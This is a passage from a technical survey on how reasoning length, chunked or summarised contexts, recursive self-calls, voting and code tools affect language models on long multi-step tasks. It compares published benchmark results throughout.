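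One argument is that extra tokens help only if a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. Suppose each attempt at a problem fails 90% of the time, but the model always recognizes a correct answer. It then succeeds 65% of the time with ten attempts and 88% of the time with twenty. A model that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones gains nothing from the extra attempts.

Two tasks supported this. In one, the model combines given numbers into an equation with a given result, and its answer is easy to check. A small Llama model trained on this task with budgets of 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving when given 8 to 16 times that budget. On the other task, multiplying long numbers, the model rarely checked its work, and 16 times the tokens raised accuracy by at most two points. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on solutions that included checks, longer reasoning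 improved its multiplication too.

Setlur and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for competition mathematics, first on easy problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with 16,000. Its accuracy continued to rise with test budgets of up to 32,000 tokens. It scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5% before this training.

The first training budget could be too small or too large. A model trained on the easy problems with 4,000 tokens did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A model trained with 16,000 tokens from the start did worse at 16,000 than the one trained with 8,000, because reinforcement learning is less stable on long traces.

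Training with a short reasoning budget can hurt a model in ways that tests on familiar problems don't show. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), raising the training budget above 256 tokens brought no clear gain on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds rose steadily, even though every model could use 4,096 tokens at test time.

### Making a model continue

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the software removes the marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues. The software can also make the model answer when its reasoning reaches a length limit.

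Zavidnyi and colleagues tried both. Forcing the original Qwen model to answer at 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 9 points on AIME and by 56 points on the science questions. The model had often reached the answer well before it would have stopped.

Forcing a model to continue reasoning helped much less. A model trained with a 4,000-token budget was given 64,000 tokens, and "Wait" was added to its reasoning up to four times. Its accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 3 points on science and 5 on coding. If the model's only problem were that it had learned to stop too early, making it continue should have restored more of the lost accuracy.

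With a total limit of 4,000 tokens, the same intervention lowered AIME accuracy by 36 points, probably because the extra reasoning left no room for an answer. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that their model used large budgets better without "Wait".

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy even when the model has a large token budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy levels off or falls as reasoning gets longer, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one of their own tests, a Nemotron model trained with a 2,000-token budget scored 4 points higher than the original model on the science questions at a 64,000-token budget, with much shorter answers.

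### Carrying over the last few thousand tokens

A model that reasons past its training budget has to read longer text than it did in training. Several methods avoid this by periodically clearing the context, so total reasoning grows while each context stays short.

The simplest method keeps mainly the end of the previous text. In *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons for 8,000 tokens. The software then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the software trims the context again. Five chunks, the first of 8,000 tokens and the rest of 4,000, give 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

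They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with one trained on ordinary chains of up to 24,000 tokens. Within that budget, the chunked model was at least as accurate. Beyond it, the ordinary model stopped improving, while the chunked model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, which takes 31 chunks. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some AIME problems. After brief further training with a 96,000-token budget, it scored 49% on AIME 2024, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

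Reasoning in chunks also takes less compute, because attention compute grows in proportion to the number of chunks rather than the square of the total length. For traces averaging about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take one H100 processor 27 months with ordinary chains and 7 months with chunks.

The method depends on the carried-over text containing everything the model still needs. Chunks of 2,000 tokens worked clearly worse than chunks of 8,000. Crosswords were a harder test because the model loses any word it has found unless it keeps repeating it. Large models not trained with chunks still solved some of the puzzles this way, but did worse than with ordinary chains.

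### Carrying over a summary

A summary can preserve results from much earlier than the last few thousand tokens. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a loop with these steps:

1. The model receives the problem and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It reads that reasoning together with the previous summary, if there is one, and writes a new summary of at most 2,048 tokens.
3. The software deletes the reasoning.
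4. The model receives the problem and the new summary, and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens again.

The loop usually runs for 12 rounds, which allows 192,000 tokens of reasoning, and the answer comes from the last round.

In one example, the task is to find distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. After the first round, the model's summary gave a candidate answer of 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, which add up to 855. The model began the second round by checking this answer, which is correct. The model most often used summaries to check earlier answers. In other cases, it tried a different approach or repeated the old one.

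Wu and colleagues applied the loop to a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with and without training it to reason from summaries. The table includes results from the November 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which took place after the original model's release.

| Model and method | Tokens allowed at test | HMMT | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one chain | 16,000 | 40% | 46% |
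| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 32,000-token budget, one chain | 32,000 | 48% | 55% |
| Original, rereading its whole previous attempt | 192,000 | 50% | 54% |
| Original, with summaries | 192,000 | 57% | 59% |
| Trained to use summaries | 192,000 | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen's own thinking version, one chain | 81,000 | 63% | 81% |

With 512,000 tokens, the model trained on summaries reached nearly 70% on the HMMT problems. It also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 separate attempts, so the loop does more than make occasional successes more reliable.

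The training budget of 16,000 tokens limits only one stretch of reasoning. Training covered three rounds at a time and often started from saved summaries of earlier rounds. By the end, the model had practised on summaries of far more than 16,000 tokens of work, so 512,000 tokens is less than 32 times the amount of reasoning its training covered.

Summaries that gave only the answer worked poorly. Cutting each round from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but rounds of 4,000 tokens also worked poorly. Nearly half of the attempts at that length ended before reaching an answer, and the model tended to start over.

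### Calls to fresh copies

In both methods above, the model follows a single line of reasoning. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) let a model hand a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, which can do the same in turn. The model writes the subproblem in a call command. An outside program then sets the current text aside and starts a copy that sees only the subproblem. When the copy writes a return command with its answer, the program deletes the copy's reasoning, adds the answer to the original text, and lets the original continue.

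For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a logical formula with 20 variables can be true. The model calls a copy of itself to try the formula with the first variable set to true, and if that fails, it calls another with that variable set to false. Each copy does the same with the next variable. A full search covers 1,048,576 combinations, but at most 21 contexts exist at any time. Each holds only the formula, the values chosen so far and one or two answers.

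Yang and colleagues prove that, with recursion, contexts of length *S* are enough for any problem solvable in time exponential in *S*, provided that *S* is at least the length of the input. An ordinary chain may need an exponentially long context for the same problems. A model with summaries can solve only problems whose working memory fits in the context, and no other method that keeps a single sequence of text can do better. Recursion is therefore more powerful than summaries if, as most theorists believe, some problems solvable in exponential time need more working memory than the context can hold.

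In the proof, the model simulates a Turing machine by answering questions such as what a given cell contains after step 1,000,000. Writing that step number takes only 20 binary digits, so the context stays short. To answer, the model calls copies of itself with similar questions about the previous step.

This reduces the context needed but not the amount of work. The outside program may have to store as many suspended contexts as the machine has steps. The same question can also come up repeatedly, which multiplies the tokens unless the program saves the answers.

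Recursion does not shorten the input either, since a copy of the model still has to read whatever it needs. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) deals with long inputs by storing the text in a Python session, where the model writes code to select passages and pass them to fresh model calls.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on logical formulas and on evaluating Go positions on a 4 × 4 board. In Go, a small model trained with calls and returns did better on longer searches than models that kept everything in one context. The model learned to carry out a search procedure from traces written by an exact solver, so it did not have to invent one.

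Methods that use chunks, summaries or self-calls fall between written reasoning and tool use. The model does every step of the calculation itself, but an outside program, much like a memory tool, stores text and controls what the model sees.

### A million moves, one per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate call with a fresh context for every move of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

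By the horizon formula from the previous section, a single unaided chain would need an error rate of 0.693 / 1,048,575 per move, or one error in 1.5 million moves, to have an even chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. A 95% chance would require one error in 20 million. At 10 tokens per move, the list of moves would also fill a 256,000-token context window about 40 times.

Each call contained the rules, the positions of the discs, the previous move and a complete procedure:

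- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

In each call, GPT-4.1 mini replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the next call. The experiment tests only execution, because the model did not have to discover a method.

An outside program requested at least three replies for each move and kept requesting more until one answer led every other by three votes. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree. The right answer then wins with probability

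*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

where *k* is the required lead. This is because every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins has a mirror image in which the right answer wins. The mirror image has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely.

The table gives the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead | One reply in 1,000 is wrong | One reply in 100 is wrong |
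|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first reply decides) | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% | practically zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting stays practical for much longer tasks. Voting works much worse when each call covers many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would get all 1,000 moves in a sequence right, so voting would have almost no correct replies to choose from.

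The calculation assumes that errors are independent. To reduce repeated errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disc lying under another as movable. It then found three legal moves where the procedure should allow only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

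The format check also rejected any reply whose new positions did not include each of the 20 discs exactly once. The program therefore caught some errors in the disc positions as well as badly formatted replies, although it never computed a move itself.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, but one needed 18 because the model repeatedly tried to move the wrong disc. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the researchers added discs. The added discs made the puzzle far longer without lengthening any single call, so the result demonstrates length generalization for the problem but not for the trace.

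In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model decide how to split up a problem. With voting at each stage, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. These problems are far smaller than the million-move puzzle.

### Steps that are hard in isolation

Pushkin and Abbé identified a few steps in Checker Jumping that models usually get wrong, and voting does not help with these. A model called once per move also has no chance to notice an error later and go back. GPT-5.2 did better on large boards when it could make several moves per call than when it made only one.

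Their remedy, LEAD, adds some context back. The model first predicts the next move several times, and if all the predictions agree, the program accepts it. If they differ, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The program discards plans that contradict moves it has already accepted. It then counts each remaining plan as a vote for the current move, until one move leads by three votes.

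Starting earlier can make a model much more accurate on a hard step. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started just before that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

With o4-mini, voting on single moves broke down beyond 11 checkers per side. LEAD solved the 13-per-side puzzle, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of attempts. Each attempt used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves and 460,000 for one reply per move.

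Most of the errors came from copying the board. In the difficult positions that Pushkin and Abbé inspected, the models left out or added a checker in a long row of identical ones. Repeated symbols cause the same difficulty in the theory of length generalization. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or squares as signposts, but they did not test this. A simpler remedy might be to reject any board of the wrong length, much as Meyerson and colleagues rejected positions with missing discs.

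## Comparisons: the same problems with and without tools

A model that fails on a long problem may have made a mistake in one of many steps, or it may have misunderstood the problem. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the same model the same problems with and without a tool such as a code interpreter, which can carry out the steps but can't correct a misunderstanding.

### Finding the next term of a hidden rule

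Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task that gets longer without needing any new ideas. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The model has to uncover a hidden rule one term at a time. The rule's input is a row of switches and 12 data bits. Each term has its own switch and uses three data bits. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and its three bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule's output is the parity of the terms' values.

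At depth 127, the model receives the first 127 terms and 32 new input-output examples. In every example, the switch for term 128 is on, the later switches are off, and the earlier ones are random. The model has to name the three data bits that term 128 uses. There are 220 possible triples, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

Suppose only two terms are known. Term 1 uses bits 2, 5 and 9, and term 2 uses bits 1, 5 and 7. In one example, both switches are on, every data bit is 1 except bits 7 and 11, and the output is 0. Term 1 is 1, and term 2 is 0 because bit 7 is 0, so their parity is 1. For the output to be 0, the new term must also be 1, so it doesn't use bit 7 or bit 11. Each example narrows the choice in this way, and 32 examples leave only one possible triple of bits more than 99% of the time.

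Leaving out term 1 would reverse the conclusion from this example. In general, leaving out one known term gives the wrong value for the new term in about 27% of the examples. The examples are almost useless without any of the known terms, because if just two unknown terms have their switches on, the output matches the new term's value only about 50.4% of the time. The known terms alone don't help either, because Koplow and colleagues choose each term independently. The model therefore needs the whole history at every step.

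They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with high reasoning effort. The table counts correct answers among completed requests.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, code execution | Opus, no tools | Opus, code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

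Four of Sol's requests with tools at depth 255 failed because the server was overloaded. Counting them as wrong would lower Sol's score to 88%.

Ordinary execution errors could cause a drop this steep. About half of the earlier switches are on in each example, so a solver that uses all 32 examples must evaluate about 240 terms at depth 15, 2,000 at depth 127 and 4,100 at depth 255. If a single wrong evaluation made the final answer wrong, 99.83% accuracy per term would give success rates of about 66%, 3% and 0.1%, close to Opus's results. Execution errors may still not be the cause, since a careful solver could use the spare examples to catch mistakes.

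Limited expressivity does not explain the failure. The task is in TC0, because a constant-depth circuit could test all 220 triples in parallel, and each test involves only parities.

It is less clear how much reasoning the models did, because Koplow and colleagues give no token budgets or token counts for the frontier models. A model might have checked a few examples and guessed rather than carry out a long calculation. All the requests without tools at the two larger depths finished, so cut-off answers don't explain the results there.

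The test also measures one growing step rather than a chain of 127 steps, because the model always receives the correct earlier terms. In a chain, a wrong term would corrupt many of the examples in every later step. But with an interpreter, a whole chain might be only a little harder than one step, since a correct program can find all the terms in a loop.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Galanti (2026) cautions that the task is deliberately narrow. The task does not show how often models collapse in the same way on less artificial problems.

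### A working program and no interpreter

Access to code execution could help for reasons other than running the code. Writing a program may lead the model to a better method, and exchanges with the tool give it more turns to notice mistakes.

Koplow and colleagues tested these explanations on two Qwen3 thinking models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Each model first solved a problem at depth 31 with the interpreter. The researchers left the successful program and its output in the context, gave the model new examples for the next term, and told it that it could no longer run code. It could revise its answer up to three times.

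Both models fell to the level of guessing. The smaller one got 0.2% right on its first answer and 0% after the revisions, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%. They had a correct program and several chances to reconsider, but they had to evaluate about 500 terms by hand. This is strong evidence that these models needed code execution. The control did not include Sol or Opus, which might carry out a calculation of that length more reliably.

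Both Qwen models also remained accurate at much greater depths when they could write and run code, up to ten times per problem. At depth 31, code execution increased average token use by at most about 35%, and the larger models often used fewer tokens than without it.

### Programs, simulated code and notes

Apple's study of four puzzles, *The Illusion of Thinking*, excluded tools. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, repeated the puzzles with three kinds of help:

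- The model wrote a Python program, and an interpreter ran it.
- The model wrote code and then worked out by itself what the code would do.
- The model solved the puzzle in up to five rounds, and could see only its own notes from the previous round.

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and their thinking versions each made five attempts at every puzzle size. The table shows how many attempts DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, got right at sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13.

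| Puzzle | No help | Simulated code | Notes | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5 at every size |
| Blocks World | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 3, 4, 4, 0 | 5 at every size |
| River Crossing | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 at every size | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 at every size |
| Checker Jumping | 0 at every size | 0 at every size | 0 at every size | 0 at every size |

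Simulated code didn't extend the Tower of Hanoi beyond seven discs. This fits the control experiment by Koplow and colleagues, since code organizes the steps but the model still has to carry them out. Notes helped R1 considerably in Blocks World but not at all in the Tower of Hanoi. Notes keep each round short, but every move still has to be right. With only five attempts, differences of one or two successes mean little.

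With the interpreter, each model had the same number of successes on a given puzzle at all six sizes. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved Blocks World in one attempt out of five whether there were 3 blocks or 13. Length no longer matters once the program is written, because a correct program works for every size and an incorrect one usually fails for every size.

Thinking helped the models write correct programs for Blocks World. Both thinking models succeeded in all five attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in one and the non-thinking Qwen3 in two. Thinking made no difference in the Tower of Hanoi, where all four models wrote correct programs every time, perhaps from memory.

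The River Crossing results are doubtful. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make the puzzle unsolvable for more than five pairs, yet they report four successes out of five for 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Either the boat was larger or the checking program accepted wrong answers.

No model solved Checker Jumping with any kind of help. Length can't be the reason, because the smallest puzzle takes 15 moves and has only 140 possible arrangements of the checkers. A short search program would solve it immediately. Song and colleagues don't explain the failure. The models may have misread the rules, or written their answers in a form that the checking program rejected.

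### One move per tool call

A tool can also track the state while the model makes every decision. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), the model played the Tower of Hanoi by moving one disc per tool call. The tool rejected illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could see all its earlier moves.

They compared this with asking for the whole list of moves at once, on puzzles with up to eight discs. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 started failing on smaller puzzles with the tool than without it, which suggests that losing track of the discs was not the main difficulty. With the tool, they often returned to earlier positions and made the same moves again. With eight discs, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time.

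Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random player. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices became less like either player's. The models were following habits that no longer fitted the puzzle.

Su and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the whole solution can draw on complete solutions from its training data, whereas one that acts move by move has to choose each move from an unfamiliar position. The visible history of moves may also have contributed, because a record of going in circles could lead to more mistakes, as earlier errors did in the study by Sinha and colleagues.

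Meyerson and colleagues completed their million-move Tower of Hanoi with one call per move, but each call included a complete procedure and showed only the previous move. The models in Su and colleagues' experiment had to choose every move themselves, and a tool that keeps track of the position evidently does not replace a procedure for choosing moves.

The evidence is thin, since Su and colleagues tested only two models on one puzzle and ran each test once.

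### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the transformer architecture limits exact state tracking to a few dozen steps, and that a model has to use a tool beyond this limit.

In their main task, the model receives a row of 8 to 16 numbers and has to find the shortest series of swaps between neighbours that produces a given order. Other tasks include tracing the variables in a program and writing database queries. They assume that the error rate rises steadily with each step:

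ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*

Here *d* is the number of the step, ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention weakens, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. If a single error is fatal, the chance that *m* steps all succeed is at most

exp(−*m*ε₀ − γ*m*(*m* + 1)/(2*L*))

For GPT-4o, the paper uses ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and *L* = 150, so the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points at every step.

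| Steps | Error rate at the last step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 77% |
| 22 | 4.2% | 50% |
| 30 | 5% | 34% |
| 50 | 7% | 10% |
| 127 | 14.7% | 0.002% |

They define the deterministic horizon as the point where the chance falls to 50%. It was 22 steps for GPT-4o and between 19 and 31 for the other models in the main comparison. Those models solved 24% to 42% of the problems with written reasoning and 86% to 94% with a tool.

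The tool was a ready-made solver for the task, much more powerful than an interpreter. In the swapping puzzle, the model only had to pass it the starting and final rows and report its output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison therefore gives an upper limit on the benefit of tools.

They also tested a rival explanation, that models can reason for longer but tend not to. If so, prompting or training should help. Telling the models to take as many steps as they needed raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions added 6.2 points on problems of up to ten steps but only 0.2 points on those with more than 40. They conclude from this that the limit lies in the architecture.

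### Testing the claim of an architectural limit

The rising error rate is plausible and agrees with the measurements by Sinha and colleagues and by Raju and Netrapalli. It also fits the data well, but this is expected because Guo and colleagues estimated its parameters from their accuracy measurements. The prediction depends only on the ratio of γ to *L*, so accuracy figures are not enough to determine how long attention stays usable.

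Their theoretical argument is that attention can distinguish only a limited number of states. The calculation for GPT-4o gives a capacity of about 11,275 bits, assuming 96 attention heads of dimension 128. Those figures are outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published the model's design. Guo and colleagues calculate that recording a whole 50-step solution with 16 numbers takes about 2,212 bits, so the supposed limit is about five times what the task requires.

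This undermines the theorem that training can't overcome the limit, because its proof assumes that problems beyond the horizon exceed the capacity. Guo and colleagues concede in their conference slides that capacity is "not the binding constraint" and describe the training limit as empirical. They argue instead that the information needed at each step doesn't fit, but their paper puts that information at 44 bits and the available capacity at about 100.

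One prediction, tested on models with published designs, is that the horizon should grow with the square root of the number of heads times their dimension. Four open models match this within 2%, but the formula has a constant fitted to those same four models. The models with more heads also have more layers and far more parameters, any of which could explain why they do better.

The fine-tuning evidence is weak too. It comes from one small model, and the reported average gain is 3.2 percentage points in the paper's text, 1.9 in its full table for the swapping puzzle and 0.9 in the slides. The tables also list fine-tuned scores for closed models such as Claude and o3-mini, although the paper describes fine-tuning only Llama. In another comparison, T5-Large, a much older and smaller transformer, solved 67% of 30-step problems after fine-tuning, while GPT-4o solved 23% without fine-tuning. Guo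 and colleagues attribute the difference to T5's encoder, which processes its input in both directions, but the fine-tuning could explain it just as well.

The main task also mixes choosing the steps with carrying them out. To illustrate how models lose track of positions, Guo and colleagues show a model swapping the second and third numbers in 1 3 4 2 5 and writing 1 4 3 2 5. They mark this as an error, but the model carried out the swap correctly after choosing an unhelpful move.

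Other studies have found much longer horizons, sometimes for the same models. Guo and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's horizon at 29 steps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, R1 solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves, in all five attempts without tools. A model with a horizon of 29 steps would make 127 correct moves only 5% of the time, even if its error rate never rose. In Sinha and colleagues' study, R1 could add more than 100 numbers and GPT-5 could add 2,176, although a running sum is easier to track than a row of 16 numbers. Huang, Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that followed a six-position dial almost perfectly for 160 steps.

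The range of 19 to 31 steps therefore describes particular models on particular tasks. Guo and colleagues advise using a tool for exact procedures of more than about 20 steps. This advice may still be sensible for those models, because it doesn't depend on what causes the errors.

### Competition mathematics

In all the tasks so far, a short program can carry out most of the steps. Competition mathematics is a harder test of tool use because the model first has to find a computation that would help.

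Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The benchmarks were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very difficult problems. Each table cell gives the score with the interpreter, then the score without it.

| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH-512 |
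|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78%, 63% | 68%, 52% | 51%, 36% |
| 16 | 90%, 83% | 91%, 76% | 72%, 56% |
| 256 | 97%, 90% | 97%, 87% | 82%, 68% |

On Omni-MATH, the advantage of the model with the interpreter hardly shrinks between one attempt and 256, so it solved problems that the other model almost never solved. If the interpreter had only made the model more consistent, the advantage would be largest at one attempt and small at 256. The model with the interpreter solved 15.4% of the 512 problems (about 79) that the other did not, and failed on 1.8% (about 9) that the other solved. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence, because each competition has only 30 problems and the differences are two and three problems.

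Lin and Xu also tested whether the interpreter helps only with problems that call for computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a direct application of a standard algorithm). The interpreter helped most on problems rated 4 or 5, but even on those rated 2.5 or lower, it raised the score at 256 attempts by about nine percentage points.

Their examples suggest how this is possible. One problem concerns a polygon with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, where *a* and *b* are unequal, inscribed in a circle of radius *a* + *b*. It asks how many pairs of *m* and *n*, each up to 100, allow such a polygon. The model used geometry to turn this into an equation with one unknown, then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. In another problem, it guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, tried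 other cases numerically, and then looked for a proof. The interpreter lets the model test ideas easily, though it cannot supply the geometry or the proof.

But some of the difference could come from training, because the model with the interpreter had gone through reinforcement learning, while the model without it appears to be the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu point to earlier findings that reinforcement learning without tools mainly helps when a model gets few attempts and can hurt when it gets many, which makes training a less likely explanation for the gap at 256 attempts.

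The token limit may matter more. Every attempt had to finish within 16,384 tokens, the same limit as in training, and results from Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that training with a limit teaches a model to finish within it. A fairer test would train both models with the same limit or give both far more tokens.

Using the interpreter more often did not make the model more accurate. By default, it did most of its reasoning in text and first ran code after about 4,000 tokens. Lin and Xu first added a bonus for earlier code use to the reward for a correct answer, but training became unstable. The training method compares each attempt with others on the same problem, so when all of them were correct, only the bonus distinguished them, and about half were penalized despite being correct. Training became stable when the bonus was limited and added after this comparison. The model then first ran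 code after about 1,000 tokens and used it 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

### How tool use fails

An interpreter makes errors in execution rare, so most of the remaining errors occur before or after the program runs.

The most obvious failure is a wrong program. A model that works through a long puzzle by hand may still solve the small versions, but a wrong program often solves none of them, as with DeepSeek-V3's programs for River Crossing. Other programs fail only in some cases. The polygon program looks for a solution by checking whether an expression changes sign between the two ends of a range, so it would miss any pair for which the expression crosses zero twice within the range. An interpreter runs such a program as written and returns a number that looks as trustworthy as a correct one.

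Some problems are hard to turn into a program. Lin and Xu's lowest rating is for problems that computation cannot solve, such as those that ask for a formal proof or involve uncountable sets. A program can still check examples, but a pattern that holds in every example may not hold in general. Models can also fail on problems that a short program can solve, such as Checker Jumping. Its rules are precise, but none of the 120 attempts with an interpreter succeeded.

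Models can also fail to use a tool that would help. Before Lin and Xu rewarded their model for using code earlier, it ran no code in 4 of 16 attempts at one difficult AIME problem.

A model can still make mistakes when it writes a tool's correct result into its answer. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o had an exact solver, but its accuracy fell from 94% on problems of up to ten steps to 82% on those with more than 50. The solver is just as reliable on longer problems, but the model has more steps to copy and explain.

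Many of these mistakes are easy to repair if the model sees what its program did. Koplow and colleagues varied how many times a model could run code at depth 127. One run was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model. The 4-billion-parameter version often failed with a single program, and became reliable only when it could read the result or error message, correct the program and run it again.

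Their task suits revision because a program can test a proposed term against all 32 examples. Song and colleagues' models could not revise their programs this way because the interpreter's output went straight to the checking program. A model that could run its Checker Jumping program on the smallest puzzle and inspect the moves might have noticed an error. Revision helps less when a wrong answer looks plausible and nothing in the problem contradicts it, as can happen with a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number.

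## Deployed systems: long results from reasoning and tools together

Commercial AI systems now work on some tasks for most of a day, and some of their results are longer than any in the experiments above. These results show what current models achieve at full scale, but not why they achieve it. Only the developers know how long the training traces were. A system may also reason, run code and search the web in one session, so outsiders can't easily tell which of these led to a given result.

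The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is a pair of published scores for one model, with and without tools.

### Published scores with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, includes five such pairs.

| Benchmark | Task | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD | write a program that draws a machine part shown in pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
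| Chartography | read values from specialized charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer expert questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | solve research-level mathematics problems with a definite answer | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | answer questions about professional documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score is the volume that the model's part and the real part share, divided by the volume they cover together.

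Tools roughly doubled the scores on the two visual tasks. In both, the model had a computer containing the image files and a tool for cropping images. It could enlarge part of a chart and analyse it with code, or run its own drawing program and compare the result with the pictures. These tools mainly helped the model see details and check its work, rather than doing a long calculation for it.

The gain in mathematics was small, at five attempts out of 196 (four at each of ArXivMath's 49 problems). The model was already close to the maximum without tools, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model's training data included some of the source material. On professional documents, tools made no difference to Fable 5.1's score, though they raised the scores of two other Claude models by about two and four points.

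Several companies' models have pairs of scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The first three rows below come from *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model. The next two come from R&D World (2026), and the last two from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
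| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Among the Claude models, the gain from tools shrank as the score without them rose. Newer models may know or work out more of the answers without tools, and searching or computing may not help with the questions they still miss. But the test conditions also changed. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, another summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools, while Fable 5.1 was limited to 1 million.

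Differences between models can outweigh the effect of tools. The software company Vellum lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools, less than Fable 5.1 scored without them. Safeguards also affect scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%.

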